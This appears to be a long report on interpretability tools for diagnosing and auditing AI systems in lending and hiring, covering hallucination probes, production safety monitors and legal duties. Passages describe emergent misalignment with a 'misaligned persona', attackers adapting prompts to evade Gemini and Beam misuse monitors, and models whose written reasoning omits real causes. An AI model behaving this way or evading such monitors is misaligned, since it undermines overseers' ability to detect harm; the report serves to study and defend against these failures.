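These figures cover only the wrong calls. The paper's comparison makes the classifier look better because it uses averages that include the correct calls, which raises recall for GPT-OSS from 0.53 to 0.86. Even the lower figures may overstate the classifier's performance. For two of the models, they cover as many calls as the whole dataset contains, although Healy and colleagues say they set aside only a fifth of it for testing.

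Repeated runs outperformed the classifier on every measure except recall for Qwen-7B, and two thirds of the classifier's alarms on that model were false. The classifier is faster because it uses activations the model has already computed. Speed matters for stopping a payment before it is sent, but much less for an engineer investigating yesterday's complaint. Repeated runs can miss errors that an agent makes consistently, such as misreading monthly income the same way every time.

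### Answers that the documents do not support

In many business assistants, a search step finds relevant passages in company documents, and the model writes an answer from them. A lender's assistant may tell a customer that the lender waives a fee even though no passage mentions a waiver. Engineers call this a hallucination, a fluent statement with no support in the source.

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting such statements on the same answers. The probes used the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while the judges were language models given only the passages, the question and the answer. The scores below show how well each method ranks unsupported answers above supported ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

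| Task | Best probe | Qwen3-4B trained as a judge | GPT-5.4-mini, untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 88.0 | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| Summarising | 82.8 | 91.8 | 82.0 |
| Describing data records | 85.3 | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| Answering questions, with Qwen3-4B as the writer | 78.4 | 87.0 | 84.6 |

The trained judge scored highest in every row. It is the same model whose activations the probes use, so size doesn't explain its lead. Other models wrote the answers in the first three rows, which may have put the probes at a disadvantage. In the last row, the probes used activations from the model that wrote the answers, but they still trailed the judge by almost nine points. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its own words did even worse, and the best combination of them scored 69.0.

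A probe can use the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer, which matters to a lender that rents a closed model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) argues that an unsupported claim is a mismatch between two texts, so any capable model that processes both will show signs of it. In *InterpDetect* (2025), a classifier trained on such signals did better than nearly all the language models it was compared with, but worse than GPT-5 and the commercial checker RAGAS. The method detects errors but doesn't diagnose them, because a stand-in model's activations can't explain why the original model made the claim.

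Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, aimed to build a detector that also indicates the kind of error. One of their features in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. On answers by Llama-2-7B, their detector scored 84 on the same scale, against 75 for the best earlier method that used activations. The competing text-only methods also ran on Llama-2-7B, an old model, so the result doesn't show that features outperform a strong model used as a judge.

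The detector also generalized poorly between some datasets. When Xiong and colleagues trained it on one set of summaries and tested it on a broader collection, it scored 53, barely above chance. It scored 80 when they trained it on the broader collection and tested it on the summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same weakness across several methods, none of which was consistently best, and attributes it to cues specific to each dataset. The lender would therefore need labelled answers about its own products, which it could instead use to train a judge.

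Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the model could correct its answers after receiving the detector's findings. Two people reviewed 45 answers and found unsupported content in 32 of the originals, in 28 after the model received a general warning, and in 25 when the feedback also pointed to the suspect words. The decline is encouraging, but more than half of the revised answers were still faulty. It is also unclear how much simply asking the model to check its answers would have helped.

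The case for using activations is stronger when the assistant answers from general knowledge, with no document to check the answer against. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 87, and 90 with small trainable additions to the model. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, scored 71. Another language model with web search labelled the probes' training examples. It agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 items and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound items in a test with planted errors, so the labels were somewhat noisy. Checking every claim by web search would be a more natural alternative to the probes than semantic entropy, but it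 is far slower and more expensive.

Checking both before and after the model writes its answer can also help engineers locate a fault. Parchiev and colleagues did this for an assistant that stores notes from past conversations. The first check tests whether the retrieved notes are enough to answer the question, and the second tests whether they support the answer. A failure at the first check points to the search or the stored notes, while a failure only at the second points to the model.

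When GPT-5.4-mini did both checks, the accuracy of the answers the assistant gave rose from 62% to 79%. With probes, it rose to 77%. The assistant withheld about a third of its answers in both cases, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell, from 62% to about 51% with the text-only checks. This trade-off may suit a lender that can pass the withheld questions to staff.

### Tracing a habit to features or training data

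Some faults appear after training and affect many answers. The best-documented diagnosis of such a fault by a provider is OpenAI's 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or bad advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how researchers first compared a model before and after the harmful training and picked out the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They then altered these features to see how the model's answers changed. In GPT-4o, several of the features whose activity had risen most corresponded to a "misaligned persona", roughly the voice of a character with bad intentions, and were causally linked to the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features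 suppress emergent misalignment* reports that many of the features whose activity had fallen most related to helpful assistants and were causally linked to good behaviour.

OpenAI repaired the models by training them further on a few hundred harmless examples. An engineer could have tried that without knowing about any feature, so the diagnosis helped more to explain the fault than to fix it. OpenAI had also introduced the bad advice itself, so it already knew the cause. The work shows that comparing features can recover a known cause in a large commercial model, but it is weaker evidence that the method can diagnose an unexplained fault in a product.

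*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traced a harmless quirk of the open model Tulu 3 to its training data. It used autoencoder features to search the data for accidental patterns and found that mathematics prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the model's answers. Anyone who has the data can vary those examples and retrain the model. An ordinary text search will also find such a phrase in the data once someone has noticed it.

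If a lender's assistant started promising fee waivers after fine-tuning on old customer chats, the engineer should probably search those chats for waivers before comparing features, because the search takes less work.

### Faults between components

All of these methods examine one model at one moment. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that this often misses the source of an agent's failure. An agent combines a model with memory, tools and often other agents, and an error can pass through several of them before anyone notices. In their example, a misreading at one step distorts the reasoning two steps later, the choice of tool four steps later and the final action seven steps later. Even a perfect explanation of the final action would not show the engineer where the error began.

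They add that the available records are hard to combine. A list of important tokens and a log of executed actions have no common unit, so an engineer can't weigh one against the other. When a live system serves many customers at once, it may even be hard to tell which records belong to the failed request. Few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or messages between agents.

Zhu and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment that measures how often faults arise between components. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, gives some support by listing causes of wrong tool calls that lie partly outside the model, such as poor documentation and tools that have changed since the agent learned to use them. The Barclays study can't show how often such faults occur, because it scores each step against a recorded next action. If an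 outdated database entry had misled the agent three steps earlier, its scoring would still place the error at the step where the wrong action appeared.

Different records can locate different faults:

| Record | Faults it can locate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tool descriptions | Missing instructions; a tool that the agent could not call or that had a misleading description | Why the model ignored a clear instruction |
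| Tool calls and their results | A skipped call, wrong inputs, an error or outdated data from the tool | Why the model chose that call |
| Retrieved passages and memory entries | A failed search; a stale or wrong note | Why the model misused a correct passage |
| Messages between agents | A fact that one agent dropped or altered in passing it on | What caused the change inside the model |
| Activations at the failed step | Whether a need for a tool, or a sign of an unsupported claim, was readable there | Faults outside the model; whether the model used the signal, unless someone intervenes |
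| Training data and earlier versions of the model | The origin of a habit | The cause of a single odd answer |

To diagnose the false approval the customer received, the engineer can start with the first four rows, which need no access to the model's internals. Suppose the engineer finds in the log that the agent retrieved a note saying "application approved", which another agent had written about a different loan in an earlier conversation. The engineer can restore the exact context and run the step 20 times with the original note and 20 times with a corrected one. If the agent skips the lookup in 18 runs with the wrong note and in 1 with the corrected note, the wrong note caused most of the failures. The fix then belongs in the memory system, even if a probe would also have flagged the skipped lookup.

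If the agent skips the lookup just as often with the corrected note, and the prompt and tools are in order, the fault is probably in the model. Examining activations is then worth the effort if the lender runs an open-weight model. A probe trained on the agent's own logs could show whether the need for a lookup was readable from the activations before the answer began, and steering could test whether the signal for a tool call controls whether the agent makes one. With a closed model, the engineer can still rewrite the instructions, require the lookup in code, and rerun the same 20 tests.

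## Evidence from systems in commercial use

Most of the experiments described so far took place outside a running business. Tatsat and Shater, for example, tested their agent monitor on recorded tasks, not on Barclays customers. Public accounts of interpretability tools in live products are rare, and the most detailed ones concern filters that scan messages for personal data or signs of a cyberattack, not audits of decisions about people. A lender therefore has to work out how much of this experience applies to its loan model.

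### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The Japanese technology company Rakuten has over 44 million monthly users in Japan and runs AI agents for its customers. Customers' messages to these agents sometimes contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to filter these out before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the filter the two companies built.

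The filter examines a smaller companion model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than the model that answers the customer. Both models process the same message in parallel. The software cuts the message into pieces of up to 128 tokens, records the companion's activations at layer 12, and passes them through a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A classifier then uses the active features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

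Rakuten did not want to train the filter on its customers' personal data, so the researchers trained it on messages written by a language model. They tested it on real messages, which varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data. The probe on sparse-autoencoder features kept much more of its accuracy on the real messages than probes on the raw activations did. This result differed from most earlier comparisons. The researchers suggest that the change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in other studies, or that the large share of Japanese text may have affected the result. On English text alone, the autoencoder gave no advantage.

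The best-known result from the project uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe on the same model's activations. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from the model's answers. But the probe had been trained on labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so some of the gap probably comes from that training rather than from access to activations.

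Two filters with the same F1 score of 96% can also let through very different amounts of personal data. If customers' messages contain 10,000 pieces of personal data, a filter with 99% recall and 93% precision misses 100 of them, while one with 93% recall and 99% precision misses 700. Rakuten cared most about avoiding misses, so recall is the better measure for its purpose.

The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, as a conventional classifier on synthetic data. Its recall matched the probe's when a detection had to cover a name or address exactly, and was higher than the probe's when covering at least half was enough.

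The probe was about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. The tenfold saving is more relevant, because a business would be unlikely to pay for Claude Opus 4.1 if GPT-5 Mini did the job about as well. DeBERTa would probably be cheaper still, because it is much smaller than the companion model.

Goodfire accepts that a fine-tuned classifier is sometimes the better choice. Its case for probes depends on how many things a company wants to detect. To also detect account numbers, an engineer could train another small probe on activations that the companion model already computes. With DeBERTa, the engineer would have to retrain the classifier without damaging its existing abilities, or run a second one alongside it. Probes could save substantial work for a company with dozens of such rules.

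Goodfire also argues that engineers can inspect an autoencoder's features to check that a probe relies on sensible clues. The researchers describe the features as very interpretable but do not report those results. They also give no figures for how the filter performed after Rakuten began using it. The case is good evidence that a classifier built on activations can be cheap and accurate, but not that the activations helped anyone at Rakuten understand a mistake.

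Employees of Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, wrote the report with employees of its client, and both groups had reasons to present the project as a success. But they included the comparison with DeBERTa, which weakens their case and makes the rest of the report more credible.

### Monitors that providers run on their own models

Google runs probes on the user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed these probes. In their published tests, they probed Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

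Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores, so it can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. Suppose ten harmful tokens score +5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the average is +1 and the probe catches the request. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest scores, which would be +5 in both prompts, instead of the average. Training ordinary probes on long prompts would have given similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold. Rakuten's filter limits the same problem by cutting messages into short pieces.

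They also combined a probe with a language model that acts as a judge. If s is the probe's score and there are two thresholds, the rule is:

- s at or below the lower threshold: let the prompt through
- s at or above the upper threshold: flag it
- s in between: ask the judge

Using a cheap probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for the rest produced fewer errors than using the judge alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. A lender could use the same arrangement to check its customer assistant's answers.

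Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts. A newer monitor appears to do better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. In a replay of attacks on Beam, it reduced their estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the replay tested the probe only on attacks that people had designed without it in place. Attacks also counted as blocked if the probe raised an alarm by the end of the response, when Beam may already have written most of the harmful answer.

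On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. The researchers had set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. If a bank's security team had 200 legitimate conversations of similar difficulty a day, about ten could trigger an alarm.

A language model produced the probe's training labels by reading the conversations, so the comparison with Kimi K3 doesn't show that activations contain evidence of misuse that is missing from the text. The labelling used far more computation than is practical for a live monitor, and the probe learned from over a million labelled passages to reproduce those judgments quickly. The labelling process also left out passages on which its judgments conflicted, which are probably the hardest to classify. The probe's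 clearest advantage is speed. With 64 simultaneous users, it slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor.

OpenAI monitors its agents partly with classifiers that read activations at every token and pass suspicious cases on for further investigation. Anthropic used activations in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Orgad and colleagues cite as an example of interpretability research that led to a concrete and tested use.

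A provider that monitors for cyberattacks may stop a criminal from misusing a lender's account. But none of these monitors checks whether a model treats loan applicants differently by race, so an application that triggers no alarm could still be denied unfairly. The monitors may also interrupt legitimate work, because a request to test the lender's own login page can look much like a request to break into someone else's.

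These monitors differ from an audit more basically in what they look for. Rakuten's filter and the probes for Gemini and Beam all detect something that a careful reader could in principle find in the text, though using activations is cheaper and faster. An auditor who asks whether an applicant's name affected a denial is looking for a cause, which no one can find just by reading the application.

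### How well firms understand the systems they buy

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, is the fourth in a series of surveys of UK financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35% two years earlier.

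Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the survey. These figures are self-reported, and a firm that has never tested a supplier's claims may still believe it understands the product, so the true level of understanding could well be lower.

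Firms had seemed somewhat more confident in 2024, when, according to Tech Monitor, 34% said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they partially did. That question covered all their AI, not just systems from outside suppliers, so the two results do not establish a decline. The technology was also different. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of AI uses. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. Nobody understands a large language model as completely as a bank may well understand a scoring formula with twenty inputs.

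Lack of transparency is a common concern but not the main one. In the 2026 survey, 34% of firms named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on using them, while 40% named security and resilience. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that financial firms in a global survey still rank lack of explainability among the main risks of AI.

Firms concerned about transparency do not necessarily test their models. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full UK survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A lender without such checks would probably improve oversight more by rerunning matched applications after every update than by gaining access to the model's activations.

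So far, few firms let agents make important decisions alone. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports that 76% of banks in another survey expected autonomous AI decisions. Microsoft and the software company SAS, both of which sell AI products, took part in that research. The banks were also looking further ahead, so their answers are compatible with little autonomy today.

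Firms that want to check these systems report practical difficulties. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants told the Bank of England their traditional methods of validating models are under strain as generative AI and agents move into core processes. A Bank of England (2026) summary of discussions with firms says that contract negotiations with AI providers were slow because some providers knew little about the rules that financial firms must follow. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring firms and providers together to agree on minimum standards. Some also noted that changing provider may become harder once a model is part of agents throughout a business, which would leave the firm with less bargaining power when it asks for access.

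### Why interpretability tools go unused

None of those survey figures shows how many firms have tried to examine a model's activations. The reasons given for using or avoiding tools for doing so come mainly from researchers and the few companies that have built them.

Orgad and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2023 study of practitioners by Ashtari and others, argue that technical complexity discourages the use of interpretability. An engineer has to understand the model's internals and learn specialised software, and seldom makes that effort when a simpler method is available. A shortage of skilled staff makes this worse. The survey that Burges Salmon describes calls the shortage a "critical barrier to AI deployment in financial services", and people who can interpret activations must be scarcer than AI staff in general.

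Researchers also have little incentive to make their methods useful to businesses. According to Orgad and colleagues, a paper can be accepted for a new method without demonstrating any application, and reviewers may dismiss practical work as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also say that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives for little extra effort, which a business would want to see before adopting it.

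Alfano and colleagues give three reasons why companies have not widely adopted probes for monitoring. Probes tend to be less accurate than language models used as classifiers. Many classify a whole conversation at once, without showing whether the user's request or the model's reply was harmful. Probes also slow the model down too much unless a company builds them into the software that runs it. Alfano and colleagues tried to solve all three problems with their own probe, but few deployers could repeat this work because it required over a million labelled passages and control of the software that runs Beam.

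In March 2025, some Google DeepMind researchers announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders after poor results on practical tasks. Four of them, including Kramár, later worked on a simpler tool, the probes for Gemini. These probes give an engineer only a score for each prompt, without a list of labelled features to inspect, but the score is enough for a task as specific as detecting cyberattacks.

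### Options for a business that rents a closed model

A lender that rents a closed model cannot get the model's activations through the provider's interface, which is a more immediate problem than cost or expertise. The lender can switch to another model, examine something other than the model it rents, or try to persuade the provider to cooperate.

| Option | What it allows the lender or auditor to examine | Main limitation |
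|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | The activations behind each loan decision | The lender needs its own computers and specialists |
| Add an open companion model | The content of applications and answers | The closed model's decision remains unexplained |
| Ask the provider to run checks | The closed model, as far as the provider reports it | The lender has to trust the results |
| Arrange secure access for an auditor | The closed model, with tests the auditor chooses | The provider may refuse unless a law or contract obliges it |

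Developers who choose an open-weight model now give up fairly little capability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capabilities. The earlier comparison *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public ones.

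For a lender, a test on its own work matters more than any of these figures. The lender could run 1,000 past applications through both models and compare the recommendations with those of experienced loan officers. A model that is months behind at advanced mathematics may be just as good at reading a letter about a gap in employment. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, which fairly describes loan screening.

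A lender that uses an open-weight model run by a hosting company can still have the model audited. Even if the host returns only text, an auditor can download the same weights and rerun a disputed application on another machine. The lender would need to confirm that the host had not compressed or altered the weights, since a changed copy may produce different results for borderline applications.

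The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro come without the kind of evidence on race and gender that researchers have gathered about much smaller models, such as Gemma 3 12B. A lender might therefore prefer a smaller model that researchers have already studied, if that model does the job well enough. The lender would still have to validate every probe or edit on its own files.

With a **companion model**, the lender can keep using its closed model. As at Rakuten, the companion could find applicants' names so that they can be removed before the file goes to the closed model. It could also compare the assistant's answers with company documents and flag claims the documents don't support. But if a probe on the companion can infer an applicant's race from the file, this shows only that the file contains clues to race. The closed model may use those clues heavily or not at all.

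The lender can learn more by using the companion to choose what to vary in matched applications. If the companion finds a sentence that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, such as one about a community organisation, the lender can test how the closed model responds to it. This would usefully supplement the automated searches that propose attributes from a sample of 30 applications, because the companion could scan every file.

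The provider could test the model that makes the decision. A lender might supply 1,400 matched pairs of applications and ask the provider to report how much the name changes the answer scores, and whether editing the model's internal direction for race removes the effect. The provider would not have to reveal its weights or raw activations. But it would be testing its own product for a customer it wants to keep, and the lender could not easily tell a careful test from a careless one. The contract should at least specify the model version, the layers examined, a comparison with unrelated edits of equal size, and a duty to report failed tests. Negotiations are already slow, so a small lender is unlikely to obtain all these terms alone.

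The provider could give an independent auditor secure access to the model, under a strict form of the "de facto white-box" arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe. The auditor would submit the analysis code and the matched applications and receive only summary results, such as the average change in the margin. The lender would no longer have to rely on the provider's choice of test. The provider could record a digital fingerprint of the weights during the audit and in ordinary use to show that the test ran on the version that serves the lender.

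An auditor with this kind of access may be unable to give the assurance a lender wants. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is largely an unsolved problem, even when anyone can download the weights. The same difficulty applies to a claim that a model never uses race. An auditor could more reasonably report that, on the lender's current prompt and a stated set of applications, changing the name moved the margin by less than a stated amount. The auditor could also report that the tools used found deliberately planted biases of a similar size.

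Such audits would be more affordable if lenders that use the same model jointly paid one auditor to develop and validate the internal tests. Each lender would still need its own result, because a gap can depend on the wording of the lender's prompt, so the auditor would run the tests on each prompt separately.

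## Legal rules, supervisory guidance and court cases

The main rules for lenders and employers call for a firm to show its results for different groups, its reasons for individual decisions, or a record of how its staff chose, tested and supervised the system. None of them requires anyone to examine a model's activations. Evidence from inside the model can help a firm meet these rules, but an opponent may also use it against the firm. The table gives the legal position in early December 2026.

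| Rule | Start date | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for credit and hiring systems | 2 December 2027 | Process: documents, logs, human oversight |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), right of access | In force | Reasons for an automated decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, refusal notices | In force | Specific reasons |
| New York City Local Law 144, hiring tools | In force | Outcomes by race and sex |
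| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Reasons, notices and records |
| US bank guidance on model risk | In force, but not for generative AI | Process |
| UK bank guidance on model risk, SS1/23 | In force | Process, including for bought-in models |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | 1 May 2027 | Process, including for bought-in models |

### European duties for credit and hiring systems

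The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Most duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that installs a system in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, although replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption.

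Article 13 requires the builder of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and guard against relying on it too much. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, which could include a display of labelled features from a sparse autoencoder or a button that reruns a loan application with a different income. The button is cheaper and probably more useful to a loan officer.

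Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system, tell applicants about it and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a lender that expects disputes, because an auditor can't rerun an old application without the original prompt and model version. Article 27 also requires lenders that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not most private employers, to evaluate the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

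Article 86 gives people adversely affected by a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty falls on the deployer and applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The right's start date is less clear. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of August 2026 seems to stand. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. An applicant who relied on Article 86 against a lender today would probably fail.

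The amendment also comes closer than the original Act to giving businesses access to a model. A lender that adapts a general-purpose assistant to screen loans can become legally responsible for it as the builder of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This could support a request to audit the model's internals, though the text mentions neither weights nor activations. The supplier can avoid the obligation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and many presumably will.

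Regulators have stronger powers, but Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient.

To measure approval gaps between ethnic groups, a lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The original AI Act allowed only the builders of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the change creates no obligation to look for bias.

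Two of the conditions affect the choice of audit. A firm may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, so it should start with matched applications about invented people. It also must not transfer the data to other parties or give them access, which could prevent an outside auditor from receiving the files. If a probe infers the ethnicity of real applicants from the model's activations, its output is probably sensitive data too, since the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that information revealing a sensitive trait indirectly can count. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so a lender has more freedom to test for those.

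### What counts as a reason for refusing credit

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The case concerned a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check.

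The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested that the company could say how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

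These rules may still apply to the lender even though a loan officer approves each recommendation. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the specific principal reasons for the rejection. Under its implementing rule, Regulation B, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender therefore cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to explain. The nine codes in the lender's two-line format were designed for reporting to the government, and an applicant who receives only "collateral" or "other" has not received a specific reason.

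The commentary also describes a way to choose reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. It compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A language model doesn't award separate points, but a lender that can see answer scores could adapt the method. Suppose the model denies an application with a margin of −0.9, and the lender replaces one field at a time with a value typical of applicants who were barely approved:

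| Change to the application | New margin | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio from 46% to 36% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Savings from $8,000 to $12,000 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Time in current job from one year to four | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The debt ratio is clearly the principal reason here. The increases from single changes won't always add up when the changes are combined, because savings may affect the model's output only when debt is high, so the lender should also test changes in pairs. If the lender sees only the letter and not the margin, it can tell which single changes reverse the decision but not how much the other changes matter.

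An internal trace, such as a record of which activations carried the debt ratio to the final token, would not be an adequate notice by itself. It would be no more useful to an applicant than the formula that the EU court rejected. The trace could help a lender show that a stated reason was accurate, especially if removing those activations also removed the effect. But Méloux and colleagues found that several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour, and a court would have little reason to prefer a trace to rerunning the application, which anyone can follow. The model's written reasoning is no substitute either, because it can omit what caused the decision.

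Suppose the lender also changes the applicant's name, and the margin rises by 0.2. The debt ratio is still the largest factor, so the notice may be accurate. But the model has treated the applicant differently because of a name associated with race, and an accurate notice doesn't make that lawful.

### How US law treats unequal results

Federal agencies now pay much less attention to unequal results than they did when most of the research on language models and lending began. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", which covered disparate impact, from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists two other changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

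The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair lending enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* takes no side but says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On employment, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

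An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The main federal law on employment discrimination expressly covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, does too. Private plaintiffs can still sue under both. A mortgage lender that stopped measuring approval gaps because the CFPB was no longer focused on them would be taking a considerable risk.

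The change makes evidence about causes more important. If a regulator cannot rely on unequal results, it has to show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected attribute. Matched applications are well suited to this when they vary the applicant's name. They help less when they vary the neighbourhood, because the question is then whether the lender knowingly used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A test of the model's internals might show that neighbourhood affects the decision through the same direction as race. But disparate treatment law concerns people's intentions, and it is unsettled how a court would infer a lender's intention from the workings of a model the lender bought.

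**New York City** asks employers for outcomes directly. Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools within the year before they are used, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

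If a tool selects 70% of one group and 55% of another, the ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.79. Federal agencies have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws.

A model can also have a good impact ratio and still treat candidates unequally. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b would have had a ratio of about 0.99, even though it treated matched candidates differently. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability.

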